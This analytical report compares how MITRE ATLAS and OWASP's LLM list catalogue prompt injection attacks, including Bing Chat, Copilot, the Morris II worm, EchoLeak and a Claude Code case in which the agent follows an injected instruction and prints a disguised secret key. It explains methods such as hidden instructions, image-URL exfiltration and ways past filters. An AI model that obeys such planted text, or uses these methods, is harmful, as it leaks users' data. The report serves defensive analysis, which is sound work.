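The tags also involve some guesswork. The MathGPT case lists the injection two steps before Initial Access, although Stumpp had to reach the model before he could inject anything. MITRE created this entry in March 2023, seven months before ATLAS had a technique for prompt injection, so it must have added some of the tags later. Counts of which tactics usually follow which would therefore partly reflect how people recorded the attacks.

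### Counting the prompt injection cases

The table sorts the 22 cases by how the prompt reached the model. It follows the step tags for the first 38 cases in the catalogue and the summaries for the other 30.

| How the prompt arrived | Exercises | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, from someone using the model or a user's account | 4 | 0 |
| In outside content | 16 | 1 |
| Unclear from the summary | 1 | 0 |
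| **Total** | **21** | **1** |

Two cases that MITRE tags as Triggered count as outside content here because their prompts arrived by email. Including one of them is debatable because it involves a customer service agent, and a customer who emails such an agent is arguably its user.

Six more exercises describe similar attacks, such as malicious instructions in calendar invitations, but don't use the phrase "prompt injection". Counting them would raise the total to 28.

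The one incident in the case studies is Skynet, malware containing a prompt injection aimed at AI scanners, which Check Point Research reported in June 2025. The sample looked unfinished because it collected files but didn't send them anywhere. This incident may be why MITRE labels prompt injection "Realized".

The tampering with Amazon Q in July 2025 could count as a second incident, although a syntax error kept the attacker's prompt from running. ATLAS therefore has at most two incidents, and both attacks failed.

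From MathGPT onwards, ATLAS has 39 exercises and 13 incidents. Prompt injection appears in 21 of the exercises but only one of the incidents. In the other 12 incidents, attackers stole credentials for cloud models, uploaded malicious software or used deepfakes to pass identity checks, among other things.

One of those incidents is especially relevant to the email assistant. An attacker published a working connector that let agents send mail through a service called Postmark, used Postmark's name for it, and waited until it had over 1,000 downloads a week. In September 2025, a new version secretly copied every outgoing message to the attacker. As with some other malicious tools, this needed no prompt injection.

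ATLAS therefore agrees with OWASP's incident data that recorded attacks rarely involve prompt injection. Both sources would miss an injection that nobody noticed.

#### What counts as an exercise

The Exercise label covers very different tests. Stumpp attacked a live website and disabled it. In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly published a poisoned add-on for ClawdBot, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. The add-on only warned them, but it could have taken over their systems. By contrast, Zenity attacked a customer service agent that it had built, modelled on one that McKinsey used.

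The first two tests affected systems that other people relied on, while Zenity's showed what could happen if a company built its agent the same way. All three cases have the same label, so a reader who wants evidence about deployed systems has to check what each test targeted.

MITRE has also used the word "incidents" loosely. In 2023 it called the ChatGPT plugin attack an incident, but this appears to be a case that MITRE now labels an exercise in its ATLAS data.

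### Two attacks that needed the user's help

In the ATLAS entry on the Bing Chat attack, Kai Greshake hid the instructions on a web page by setting their font size to zero. Users could let Bing Chat read the sites open in their browser, so a visitor could trigger the attack by chatting with Bing while the page was open, even without asking about the page. Bing Chat then talked like a pirate, tried to get the visitor to reveal personal details, and encouraged them to click a link with those details in its address.

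The attack was possible because the chatbot had permission to read open pages, but it caused harm only if the visitor trusted the chatbot enough to reveal something and click the link. The chatbot's pirate persona would have made many people suspicious, though a real attacker could have left it out. Willison (2023), in *1st March 2023*, admired the attack and called having chatbots read arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble". The ATLAS entry records no response from Microsoft.

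In August 2024, Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's documents and mail. Copilot indexed every email that arrived in an inbox, even unopened ones, so any outsider who knew an employee's address could add text to what Copilot searched.

The attack had three parts:

1. The email contained false bank details for a supplier, worded to match what an employee would ask before making a payment.
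2. It imitated the markers that Copilot used for retrieved documents, so the model would take the text for a genuine extract. The researchers had found these markers by probing Copilot and studying its answers.
3. Hidden instructions told Copilot to ignore all other sources and to cite the email as its reference.

An employee who asked Copilot for the supplier's bank details would get the attacker's account number, apparently backed by a company source. In an ordinary fraudulent email, the employee would see who sent the number, but Copilot presented it as an answer without showing the sender.

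The fraud didn't require Copilot to have permission to make payments or send mail. It relied on an employee who trusted Copilot's answers about the company's records and had the authority to pay. Taking away Copilot's tools would therefore not have prevented it. Having the application's own code label the source as an email from outside the company would help. The company could also confirm new bank details by calling a number it already had.

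Microsoft responded that it was investigating and continuously improving its protections, but the entry doesn't mention a specific fix. It also doesn't describe a real payment, since the final step depends on a victim making the transfer.

### Morris II and the conditions for a worm

In March 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, a worm that spread between email assistants. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated another such worm a year earlier. Morris II targeted an assistant that stored incoming mail in a database and retrieved old messages when it wrote replies.

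The attack began with an email containing a self-replicating prompt. The email was automatically added to the assistant's database. When the assistant later retrieved it to help write a reply to someone else, the prompt made the assistant include private information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, along with a copy of the prompt. If the recipient had a similar assistant, the reply went into that assistant's database and the cycle could start again.

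The worm only needed the assistant to have access to past correspondence and write replies. It didn't need a tool for searching the address book or forwarding messages. MITRE calls the worm "zero-click" but also describes the assistant's output as a "suggested reply". The worm spreads by itself only if the application sends replies automatically. If the user has to approve each reply, they might notice a stranger's phone number in the text.

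Even then, a worm grows only if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. Suppose an assistant writes replies to 20 different people while the malicious email is in its database, retrieves the email for 30% of them, and copies the prompt in half of those cases. It will send three infected replies. If 10% of recipients have a vulnerable assistant, each infection causes 0.3 new ones on average and the worm dies out. If 60% do, each causes 1.8 and the worm spreads quickly. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't tell from a successful demonstration whether a worm would spread in practice, which also depends on how many people use similar assistants and how those assistants send mail.

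Morris II is the weakest evidence about deployed systems among the cases described here, because its ATLAS entry names no target product and records no vendor response.

In a later case, from September 2025, researchers at Radware showed that an email could make ChatGPT, when connected to a user's Gmail, collect addresses from the mailbox and send the malicious prompt to those contacts. The attack, which they called ZombieAgent, used a real product, but they didn't release it among real users.

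### Claude Code and a key in the wrong place

The newest case in the July 2026 release concerns Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in automated jobs on GitHub. The agent reads bug reports, proposed changes and comments, which almost anyone can write on a public project.

Microsoft's Defender Security Research Team put a malicious instruction in such content and presented it as a compliance review. In the team's test project, Claude followed the instruction and opened a system file listing the job's environment variables, including the secret key for Anthropic's service.

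Anthropic had already removed the secrets from the sandbox, an isolated environment where shell commands ran. But Claude's tool for reading files ran outside the sandbox and could still read them. The instruction also told Claude to alter the key slightly before printing it. This kept Claude from refusing and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets from detecting the key, and the researchers could easily restore the original.

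Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Six days later, Anthropic released a version that blocked the file-reading tool from opening sensitive system files. This is the best response among the cases described here because ordinary code enforces the block regardless of what the prompt contains. Developers still have to check their own settings, because a job might leak data through other channels that Microsoft listed, such as its logs or the agent's web-fetching tool.

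Like the MathGPT attack, this one took a secret key from the environment variables of a program that processed strangers' text, even though the model was more than three years newer and had far better defences. A developer can avoid this particular loss without solving prompt injection, by keeping the key somewhere the model's tools can't reach.

### What the attacks have in common

The attackers usually put text where outsiders could already write, without breaking into anything, and the application read it with somebody else's permissions. The clearest example is PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI, an assistant for a workplace messaging service, in August 2024. The attacker had an ordinary account and posted a message in a public channel. A victim then asked Slack AI for a secret key stored in a private channel that the attacker couldn't access. Slack AI could read that channel because the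 victim could, and it retrieved both the key and the attacker's message. It then displayed a false error message with a link for logging in again, and the link's address contained the key.

Many of the fixes closed only the route that the researchers had reported. The attacks that stole data through web addresses show this well:

- **May 2023:** The security blog Embrace the Red got ChatGPT to display an image whose address contained the user's conversation.
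- **November 2023:** The same researcher did this with Google's chatbot Bard. Google allowed images only from approved domains, but one of them let anyone host a script that could record the data. Google fixed the leak without changing the list of domains, and MITRE suggests that it may now filter data out of the addresses.
- **September 2025:** OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from building or changing web addresses by itself. In the ZombieAgent attack, Radware gave it a ready-made list with one address for each character. ChatGPT opened them in the right order and spelled out the stolen data.

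Each rule blocked one way of putting data into an address, but the assistant could still contact a server the attacker had chosen. A rule that let it contact only servers the user had named would have prevented more of these leaks, but it would also have blocked many useful links and images.

Delayed instructions have also continued to work. In February 2024, Embrace the Red used one to get past a restriction on tools in Google's Gemini. In August 2025, SafeBreach researchers also used a delay against Gemini. They hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, and the instructions took effect when the user later replied with something as ordinary as "Thanks". The attack could delete appointments, stream video from the user's device, and control the windows and boiler in a connected home.

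Vendors don't always accept responsibility for a reported problem. After Pillar Security hid instructions in the configuration files of coding assistants, GitHub added a warning about invisible characters, while the maker of Cursor considered the risk the user's responsibility. Lumia Security stole login tokens from the memory of three desktop assistants and used them to inject prompts into the victims' conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports without treating them as flaws to fix, and Microsoft decided that the attack didn't qualify for a CVE number. These decisions are defensible, since an attacker who can read a computer's memory can already do a lot of damage. But they mean that a count based on CVE records would miss some attacks in ATLAS.

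A few entries show a defence that might have worked. In one, Backslash Security got Cursor to propose a command that would have sent the user's credentials to an attacker, but Cursor asked the user before running it.

### Why the cases don't give a success rate

Researchers choose which attacks to try, and many have a commercial interest. Ten of the 21 prompt injection exercises came from security companies, not counting two by Microsoft researchers. A place in ATLAS has marketing value. Trend Micro promoted its case study on exposed AI infrastructure as "both rare and highly impactful", pointing out that ATLAS had accepted only 31 cases since 2020, and mentioned its security platform in the same announcement. This probably means that the catalogue favours popular products and dramatic results. It doesn't make the attacks false, and vendors confirmed several of them by releasing fixes.

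The shortage of failed attacks is a bigger gap. All 21 exercises succeeded at least in part. A team that tries to inject an assistant and fails has little to publish, and a company whose defences worked may not want to describe them. ATLAS records a few failures by real attackers, such as Skynet, but no comparable cases of products that resisted researchers.

The entries for the main cases above also don't say how many attempts the researchers needed. For example, Zenity refined its prompt for Microsoft 365 Copilot by trial and error on a separate copy, which could mean five attempts or 500. If an injection works only 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, a researcher who tries it 300 times still has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The resulting case study could look just like one about an injection that works nine times out of ten, even though the two pose very different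 risks to a company deciding how much to spend on defence.

The growth of the catalogue doesn't measure the growth of attacks either. The number of case studies doubled from 33 in September 2025 to 68 in the July 2026 release, partly because people worked harder at collecting them, notably in the Secure AI project that MITRE (2026) describes. Some new entries also describe old attacks. HiddenLayer, another security company, showed in October 2024 that instructions in a PDF could make Claude delete a user's files, but the case entered ATLAS only in January 2026. EchoLeak took about as long to be added.

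MITRE could make the cases more informative by adding fields for the number of attempts, the product version, the active defences, and whether the target was a live service or a test system. Researchers often know these details already. MITRE could also accept well-documented failed attacks, so that developers could see which designs had withstood a serious attempt.

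## How would each catalogue record the same attack, and what would both miss?

An analyst using OWASP's LLM list would file EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, under three or four entries, while one using ATLAS would record it as a sequence of about seven techniques. Both analysts would agree that the attack began with prompt injection, but even two people using the same catalogue could disagree about most of what followed. A company could not learn from either catalogue how likely such an attack is, how much damage to expect, or which defence would have stopped it.

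### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the files and mail that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal some of that material by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack using Aim Labs' published account:

1. The email read like an ordinary business request to the employee, for example to compile confidential project files. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for instructions aimed at Copilot, but this wording got past it.
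2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed its instructions.
3. Copilot put private details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The address was for an image, which the employee's app tried to load automatically.
5. The app accepted images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so it delivered the data to the attacker's server.

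The email also told Copilot not to mention it. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Aim Labs called this the first zero-click AI vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, but did have to use Copilot.

EchoLeak's method was less new than the label "first zero-click AI vulnerability" suggests. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The 2023 attack on Google's Bard had also used an image and an approved address to steal a conversation. EchoLeak is more notable for getting past three separate defences in one widely used product.

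Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, lists the flaw as not exploited and requiring no customer action. There is no known victim. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, which is true of the researchers' demonstration.

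### The attack in both catalogues

The rows below are based on the six steps that Reddy and Gujral matched to OWASP's 2023 list. The middle columns apply OWASP's 2026 entries and the definitions in MITRE's July 2026 data to those steps. The table omits the "AML." prefix from MITRE's IDs.

| Step | OWASP 2026 | ATLAS | Reddy and Gujral (OWASP 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email contains disguised instructions | Prompt Injection | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (T0093) | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
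| Copilot retrieves the email and follows it | Prompt Injection; also ASI01 on the agentic list | RAG Poisoning (T0070); LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (T0051.001) | LLM08 Excessive Agency |
| Copilot puts private data in a link | Sensitive Information Disclosure; Improper Output Handling | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases (T0085.000); LLM Data Leakage (T0057) | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling |
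| The link becomes an image that loads automatically | Improper Output Handling | LLM Response Rendering (T0077) | LLM06 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| A Teams service fetches the attacker's address | Improper Output Handling, in part | LLM Response Rendering, in part | LLM02 and LLM06 |
| The answer doesn't mention the email | Misinformation, loosely | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (T0067) | LLM09 Overreliance, perhaps LLM02 |

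OWASP's launch post for the agentic list puts the attack under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, without dividing it into steps. MITRE has added EchoLeak to its case studies, so an analyst who needs the official ATLAS tags can find them there.

Both catalogues describe the Teams step poorly. Reddy and Gujral also compare the attack with OWASP's separate list for web applications, where this step counts as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to fetch an address for them. This type of flaw has nothing to do with language models, so a team that checked Copilot only against the LLM list could easily overlook it.

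### Where two careful analysts could differ

Even allowing for renamed entries, the two OWASP codings match exactly only in the first row. In the second row, for example, Reddy and Gujral chose Excessive Agency because Copilot brought an outsider's text into the same context as internal files, which they consider a breach of least privilege. But Copilot was meant to read mail and couldn't send any, so another analyst could reasonably record only prompt injection. A third might add Vector and Embedding Weaknesses if the attacker had worded the email so that Copilot's search would find it.

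The hardest choice in ATLAS is between Indirect and Triggered injection. The employee's question activated an email that had already arrived, which fits Triggered, but MITRE limits that sub-technique to agentic AI, so the analyst first has to decide whether Copilot was an agent. The same decision affects the choice between LLM01 and ASI01. Copilot is a borderline case under OWASP's test of tools and memory, as Respan reports it, because it could search and answer but couldn't send mail.

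It is also hard to say whether LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) applies. MITRE defines it as hiding a prompt from people, guardrails or other detection, and EchoLeak's email was worded for that purpose. But in all of MITRE's examples the text is hard to see or read, and this email was readable prose.

Some disagreements are plain mistakes. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, tags the attack with techniques including LLM Prompt Injection, a malicious link that the user opens, and poisoning of the agent's memory. It presents these as part of ATT&CK, but the names for injection and memory poisoning come from ATLAS. The link tag would fit an earlier version of the attack, in which the employee had to click, but nothing in Reddy and Gujral's account involves saved memory. Aviatrix also lists the flaw as "exploited in the wild", which contradicts Microsoft's advisory.

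The flaw's official classification in CWE, MITRE's list of software weakness types, has also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as CWE-77, command injection. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* now lists it as CWE-74, the broader class of injection flaws, and attributes that classification to Microsoft. The broader class fits better because the attacker wrote English sentences instead of operating system commands.

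Analysts can reduce the harm from such disagreements by recording why they chose each code. Someone who later wants to count attacks that abused retrieval will find the note "outsider's email mixed with internal files" more useful than the code LLM08 alone.

### The official mappings

OWASP publishes links between its risks and other frameworks. In the 2026 edition, it replaced the links under each entry with one appendix, which maps the ten risks to nine frameworks, according to SC Media. Cyber Security News names eight of them:

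- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- OWASP's own lists for agentic applications and for data security in generative AI
- the AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile, both from NIST, the US standards agency
- the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, is a larger open-source resource. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act. Keeping it current will take a lot of work because there are 1,275 possible pairs of a vulnerability and a framework.

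#### Why fixed versions matter

The appendix maps to fixed versions of the frameworks, which is sensible because identifiers change meaning between editions. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023 and Excessive Agency in 2025, and the sixth entry in 2026 is Unbounded Consumption. Reddy and Gujral cite the 2025 edition when they introduce prompt injection but use the 2023 numbers in their table. They label the column with the year, without which a reader using the 2025 list would take their LLM08 to mean Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. Cyber Security News makes a similar slip in its article on the 2026 edition by still listing Unbounded Consumption as LLM10.

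ATLAS changes even faster. Of the seven techniques in the table above, only Indirect injection and LLM Data Leakage existed when Aim Labs found EchoLeak in January 2025. MITRE added three more in March and April 2025, and the other two after EchoLeak's public disclosure. An analyst who coded the attack in January 2025 and another who coded it in 2026 could both be right with only two codes in common.

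A mapping to a fixed version of ATLAS starts to go out of date immediately. MITRE revised its description of AI Agent Tool Invocation on 31 July 2026, three days before the date on OWASP's new edition. A reader who knows which ATLAS release OWASP used can at least check what has changed since.

#### Why a mapping is not an equivalence

Linked entries have something in common but may not cover the same events. For example, every ATLAS prompt injection should count under LLM01, but accidental injections, such as the colleague's request to forward an email, count only under LLM01.

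One technique can also belong under several risks. MITRE's RAG Poisoning covers planted documents that contain instructions, which belong under Prompt Injection, and those that contain only false information, which fit Data and Model Poisoning better. Software that followed every link automatically could go from Prompt Injection to RAG Poisoning and then to Data and Model Poisoning, and so classify an email with false bank details but no instructions as a prompt injection.

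Links to controls need even more care. OWASP says organisations can use the crosswalk to see which controls address a risk and to assess gaps in their coverage. The crosswalk may show a company that it has a control for every risk, but not whether any of those controls work.

### What neither catalogue supplies

A company can't use OWASP's ranking or MITRE's evidence labels to work out how likely an attack is if it connects Copilot to its mail. It would need to know how often employees' questions retrieve outsiders' emails, how often the filters miss an instruction, and how often the model follows one. These chances also aren't independent between companies, because an attacker whose email works on one copy of a product can probably use it against every customer with the same version and settings.

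exploitDog shows a low EPSS score for EchoLeak. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days, so a low score is unsurprising once the vendor has closed the flaw. It doesn't help to predict the next flaw of the same type.

**Severity for a particular system.** Security teams usually rate a flaw with CVSS, a scoring system that runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft's advisory gives EchoLeak 9.3, which is critical, while Intruder lists it at 7.5, which is high. Intruder's score assumes a serious loss of confidentiality, no other damage, and no effect beyond the component with the flaw. The formula then adds 3.6 for impact and 3.9 for ease of exploitation:

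3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

If the scorer instead decides that the same attack crosses into another component's security authority, the formula gives 8.6. If the scorer also counts a slight loss of integrity, the score rises to 9.3, which may be how Microsoft reached its figure.

Even an agreed score for the product wouldn't show how much a particular customer could lose. EchoLeak could take only what Copilot could read for the targeted employee. The same email might get a lunch menu from one company and the terms of a merger from another, and the labels LLM01 and T0051.001 wouldn't distinguish the two attacks.

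Neither catalogue sets a pass mark for testing. Suppose a tester sends an assistant 200 hostile emails and nothing leaks. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level (roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, an attacker with 100 different emails would expect one or two to work. That might be acceptable for an assistant that reads only trivial documents such as lunch menus, but not for one that reads merger documents. OWASP recommends testing and MITRE lists techniques to test, but a vendor who claims to have "tested for LLM01" has not committed to any number of attempts or maximum failure rate. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* points out that neither OWASP list is a compliance framework.

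Neither catalogue shows whether a measure is enough. Before EchoLeak, Microsoft already filtered Copilot's input, removed links from its output and restricted where images could come from. An auditor could have ticked off all three measures, but the attack got past them. The outcome depended on which links the filter recognised and which services were on the approved list.

Reddy and Gujral try to show which defences would have stopped each step. In their matrix, a strict policy on where images can load from blocks the leak, but marking outside text for the model does not. The matrix is a useful way to think about the attack, but it isn't evidence that the defences work. They call it theoretical and say they ran no experiments, yet their explanation of its symbols refers to "our tests". They also write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses outsiders' emails to answer internal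 questions, although the matrix marks a similar measure as failing to prevent the final leak. That measure is only a default, which may explain the difference, but a developer would need to test it.

### What OWASP and MITRE say about the gaps

OWASP (2026) describes its list as a guide to "the most critical security risks", so the list is selective, and OWASP's crosswalk covers 41 vulnerabilities beyond the ten on the LLM list. OWASP also admits that it knows of no complete fix for prompt injection, so its advice is limited as well as its coverage.

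MITRE puts its caveats in individual entries, so a reader who opens one technique page may not see any of them. It says jailbreak strategies "include but are not limited to" the ones it lists. In a case study where Microsoft fixed an attack on a customer service agent, MITRE warns that "other prompts may still be effective". The entry on criminals who stole access to cloud models covers "only" the first report of an attack that was still developing in April 2025.

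Researchers could measure the gaps more directly by testing both catalogues on attacks published after their latest releases, so that neither OWASP nor MITRE had written entries with those attacks in mind. Two analysts would separately match each step of an attack to an entry in each catalogue. The share of steps with no suitable entry would measure the gaps in coverage, and the share the analysts matched differently would measure how unclear the entries are. The researchers should report the two figures separately, because a catalogue could reach full coverage by having entries broad enough to fit anything.

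## Why do practitioners treat these catalogues as standards?

Practitioners treat OWASP's LLM list and MITRE ATLAS as standards mainly because both came early, anyone can reuse them, and they gave buyers, testers and vendors the same short names for the same problems. It also helped that security teams already trusted the two organisations' older catalogues. Neither is a formal standard, however. Governments and industry groups cite both, but the official documents discussed below don't require anyone to follow either.

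### Who cites the catalogues, and who requires them

In January 2025, the UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the cyber security of AI, along with Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. The guide includes OWASP's LLM list in the minimum training for staff who build a chatbot, together with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the data protection regulator. For other systems, such as fraud detectors, Sotiropoulos recommends using ATLAS to teach developers to anticipate attacks. He also suggests that small organisations keep their training current by noting developments such as a new edition of the OWASP list.

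That is strong support, but nobody has to follow the guide. Sotiropoulos writes that developers can meet the Code's provisions in other ways. He gives no method for verifying compliance because standards bodies have a separate process for that.

ETSI, a European standards body, then turned the Code into a formal standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standard lists no normative references, which are documents a company needs in order to apply it. Its informative references may be useful but "are not required for conformance". They omit the LLM Top 10 but include ATLAS's mitigations, which ETSI cites under five of the standard's 13 principles, and OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate guide to AI security, which it cites under ten.

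The UK Code, as reproduced in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, lists "OWASP 2024" among the sources for its first principle. This probably refers to the AI Exchange, though a reader could take it for the LLM list. ETSI gives nearly the same series of sources for the same principle, with the AI Exchange where the Code has "OWASP 2024".

Other organisations use the OWASP list as a common reference. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* introduces prompt injection as OWASP's "#1 attack", and IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* repeats the ranking. Readers who meet the ranking second-hand may mistake it for a measurement, although it comes mostly from a vote. Rempe (2025), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, goes further, arranging the Cloud Security Alliance's own advice under OWASP's ten identifiers and calling the list a "standardized framework".

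The clearest example of ATLAS being treated as a standard is D3FEND, a catalogue of defences that lists the prompt injection technique under its ATLAS number. The US National Security Agency funds D3FEND, but MITRE manages both catalogues, so the listing is weak evidence of what outsiders think of ATLAS.

#### How independent the endorsements are

The UK endorsement is also less independent than it looks, because Sotiropoulos was a co-lead of the OWASP list when the government commissioned him. DSIT, the department responsible for the Code, states this on its page *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, but the guide's introduction describes him only as a security architect at Kainos, an IT company.

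One leader of the OWASP project had written the document that included its resources. When the Code came out, another leader, Scott Clinton, called their inclusion "a fantastic validation" of the project's strategy, according to OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP AI Security Guidelines offer a supporting foundation for new UK government* (2025).

The references may still be right. Officials from the department and NCSC reviewed every draft, and NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* names the data protection regulator as another reviewer. Any of these reviewers could have objected to the references. But the government also submitted the guide to ETSI as the basis for a companion to the European standard, so someone who counts official documents that mention OWASP could easily count the same author's judgement twice.

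There are links in the United States too. Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of a taxonomy of attacks from the standards agency NIST, says in a slide presentation that he is collaborating with OWASP's agent security project. Few people know this subject well, and many of them work on several of these documents. Agreement between the documents is therefore weaker evidence than if separate groups had reached it independently.

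#### Downloads and members

OWASP reported in September 2026 that the new edition had passed 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours and that the project had more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. In March, the project had reported more than 25,000 members and described its guides as "foundational references" (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026).

These figures measure interest, since joining a LinkedIn group takes one click and a person can download a PDF without reading it or changing an application because of it. There seems to be no public survey of how many companies test against either catalogue or ask suppliers about them. Most of the evidence from practice is anecdotal, such as the conference slides that list an attack on an invoice agent under LLM01, or the product pages that advertise protection against prompt injection. It shows that people use the vocabulary, but not how many build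 anything differently.

### Early, reusable and easy to quote

A company that wanted to launch a chatbot in the autumn of 2023 had little to consult besides the OWASP and MITRE catalogues. OWASP published version 1.0 in August 2023, less than a year after Willison named prompt injection, and MITRE added its own technique that October. ETSI's European Standard did not follow until December 2025. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security says that OWASP's research was one of the only resources available when he began working on the security of agents. The dates support his account, although his company sponsors the OWASP project.

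OWASP's head start explains how its list became popular better than it explains why people still use it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) gave the field a taxonomy meant to inform later standards, and NIST published a new edition in March 2025. From then on, a company could choose a free and recent reference from a government agency. OWASP's list has the advantage of being short. A manager can read its ten headings in a minute and put them on one slide, which is hard to do with a taxonomy of the whole field.

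Free access matters too, and so does permission to reuse the text. Anyone can download ETSI's standard, but its copyright notice forbids reproducing any part without written permission. OWASP licenses its project under Creative Commons terms that let anyone copy and adapt the text, even commercially, if they credit the source and share their adaptations on the same terms. A training company can build a course around the ten entries, and a vendor can print them in its reports, and each copy makes the original better known. ATLAS has spread in a similar way, through unofficial websites that republish its data.

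The identifiers may be the most useful feature. If a tester gets the email assistant to forward the bank's message and files the problem under LLM01, the developer can look up the entry, and the customer can ask the supplier what it does about LLM01 without having to explain the attack. Without the identifier, one of them might call it a jailbreak and another a data leak. Analysts can use ATLAS's AML.T0051 and its variants in the same way.

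People also benefit from using the same identifiers as everyone else. A slightly better list that nobody else used would be worse for communication, so OWASP's early lead probably reinforced itself. This would happen even if the entries were mediocre, so wide use isn't good evidence of their quality.

### The older catalogues and the auditors

Many security practitioners knew of OWASP and MITRE before they read either catalogue. OWASP modelled the LLM list on its Top 10 for web applications, and MITRE built ATLAS on ATT&CK. An analyst who already records intrusions by tactic and technique can start using ATLAS with little training.

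The familiar format can mislead readers, though. Database injection, the classic entry on OWASP's web list, has a reliable fix. The LLM list has the same format and also puts a kind of injection first, so a reader may reasonably expect prompt injection to have a reliable fix too.

The web list also had support from the payment card industry, which could impose security rules. American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment card data. In 2008, one PCI DSS requirement let companies choose between assessing their web applications for vulnerabilities and putting a firewall in front of them. The council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) advised that such a firewall should respond at least to the threats listed in "the OWASP Top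 Ten and/or PCI DSS Requirement 6.5".

This was weaker than people often assume, because the "and/or" meant a company could use the Council's own list of vulnerabilities instead, and the document is presented as supplemental information that doesn't replace the requirement. Still, it showed OWASP's name to every company that had to choose a firewall and every assessor who had to approve one.

Assessors and lawyers then treated OWASP as an ordinary part of compliance. Out-Law News described PCI Requirement 6.5 as relying on secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's. Bartels (2017) wrote in *PCI Requirement 6.5* that companies had to train developers and write applications according to secure coding guidelines. Dragu, a PCI compliance assessor, wrote in *OWASP Cheat Sheets* that companies subject to PCI rules often struggled to bring their web applications into line with the OWASP Top 10, as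 if the PCI standard required it.

The wording of PCI DSS is broad enough for practitioners to treat OWASP's catalogues as standards. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018) requires companies to base software development on "industry standards and/or best practices". Wizer's *What Developers MUST know about PCI DSS 4.0* (2025) quotes nearly the same phrase from version 4.0. A company has to show an assessor something that fits the phrase, and the assessor will recognise OWASP's name. Stanford University's *Software Development Secure Coding Guidelines and Training Policy* tells developers who work on the university's card payment services to follow professional guidelines, and gives OWASP's as the example.

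The LLM list could follow the same route. ETSI requires that AI systems withstand "adversarial AI attacks", and a company that has to prove this will probably use a list of such attacks that its assessor knows. A payment company that builds a chatbot could present the LLM list as its "best practices" under PCI DSS. But this is a prediction based on the older list, and none of the AI documents above names the LLM list even as firmly as the Council named the web list in 2008.

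### Showing diligence when there is no fix

A company sued over a SQL injection attack can show that it used parameterised queries. OWASP knows of no complete fix for prompt injection, so if the stranger's email succeeds and a customer sues over the leaked message, the company can instead show that it worked through a recognised list, trained its staff on it and tested for its first entry, prompt injection.

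A well-known list is more useful for this purpose than a better one that the judge, insurer or customer has never heard of. Direct evidence of this motive is hard to find, since few companies would admit that they chose a document because it would help them in a dispute. The explanation fits the continued demand for a list that offers no complete fix, but so does the simpler explanation that developers want advice most when a problem is hard.

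This use is not dishonest, since someone who followed recognised advice has usually been more careful than someone who followed none. But following the advice proves only effort, and the customer whose message leaked would care more about whether the assistant needed permission to email strangers.

Early publication, reuse and short identifiers explain the OWASP list's popularity among developers and vendors well, while the PCI precedent mostly explains why auditors may accept it. For ATLAS, the most important reason is probably its link with ATT&CK, which lets analysts add AI attacks to records they already keep.

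### An awareness document is not a test

OWASP describes the LLM list as a "standard awareness document" and a starting point for people new to the field. "Standard" here describes a familiar kind of document and doesn't mean that OWASP has set requirements an application can pass or fail.

PCI DSS contains such requirements, and its 2018 version lists a testing procedure beside each one. For example, someone other than the author must review each change to a company's custom code before release. The assessor reads the written procedure, interviews the people responsible and checks a sample of recent changes to see whether each one was reviewed.

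OWASP has since produced a document closer to this model, the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS). The table compares a typical item from each.

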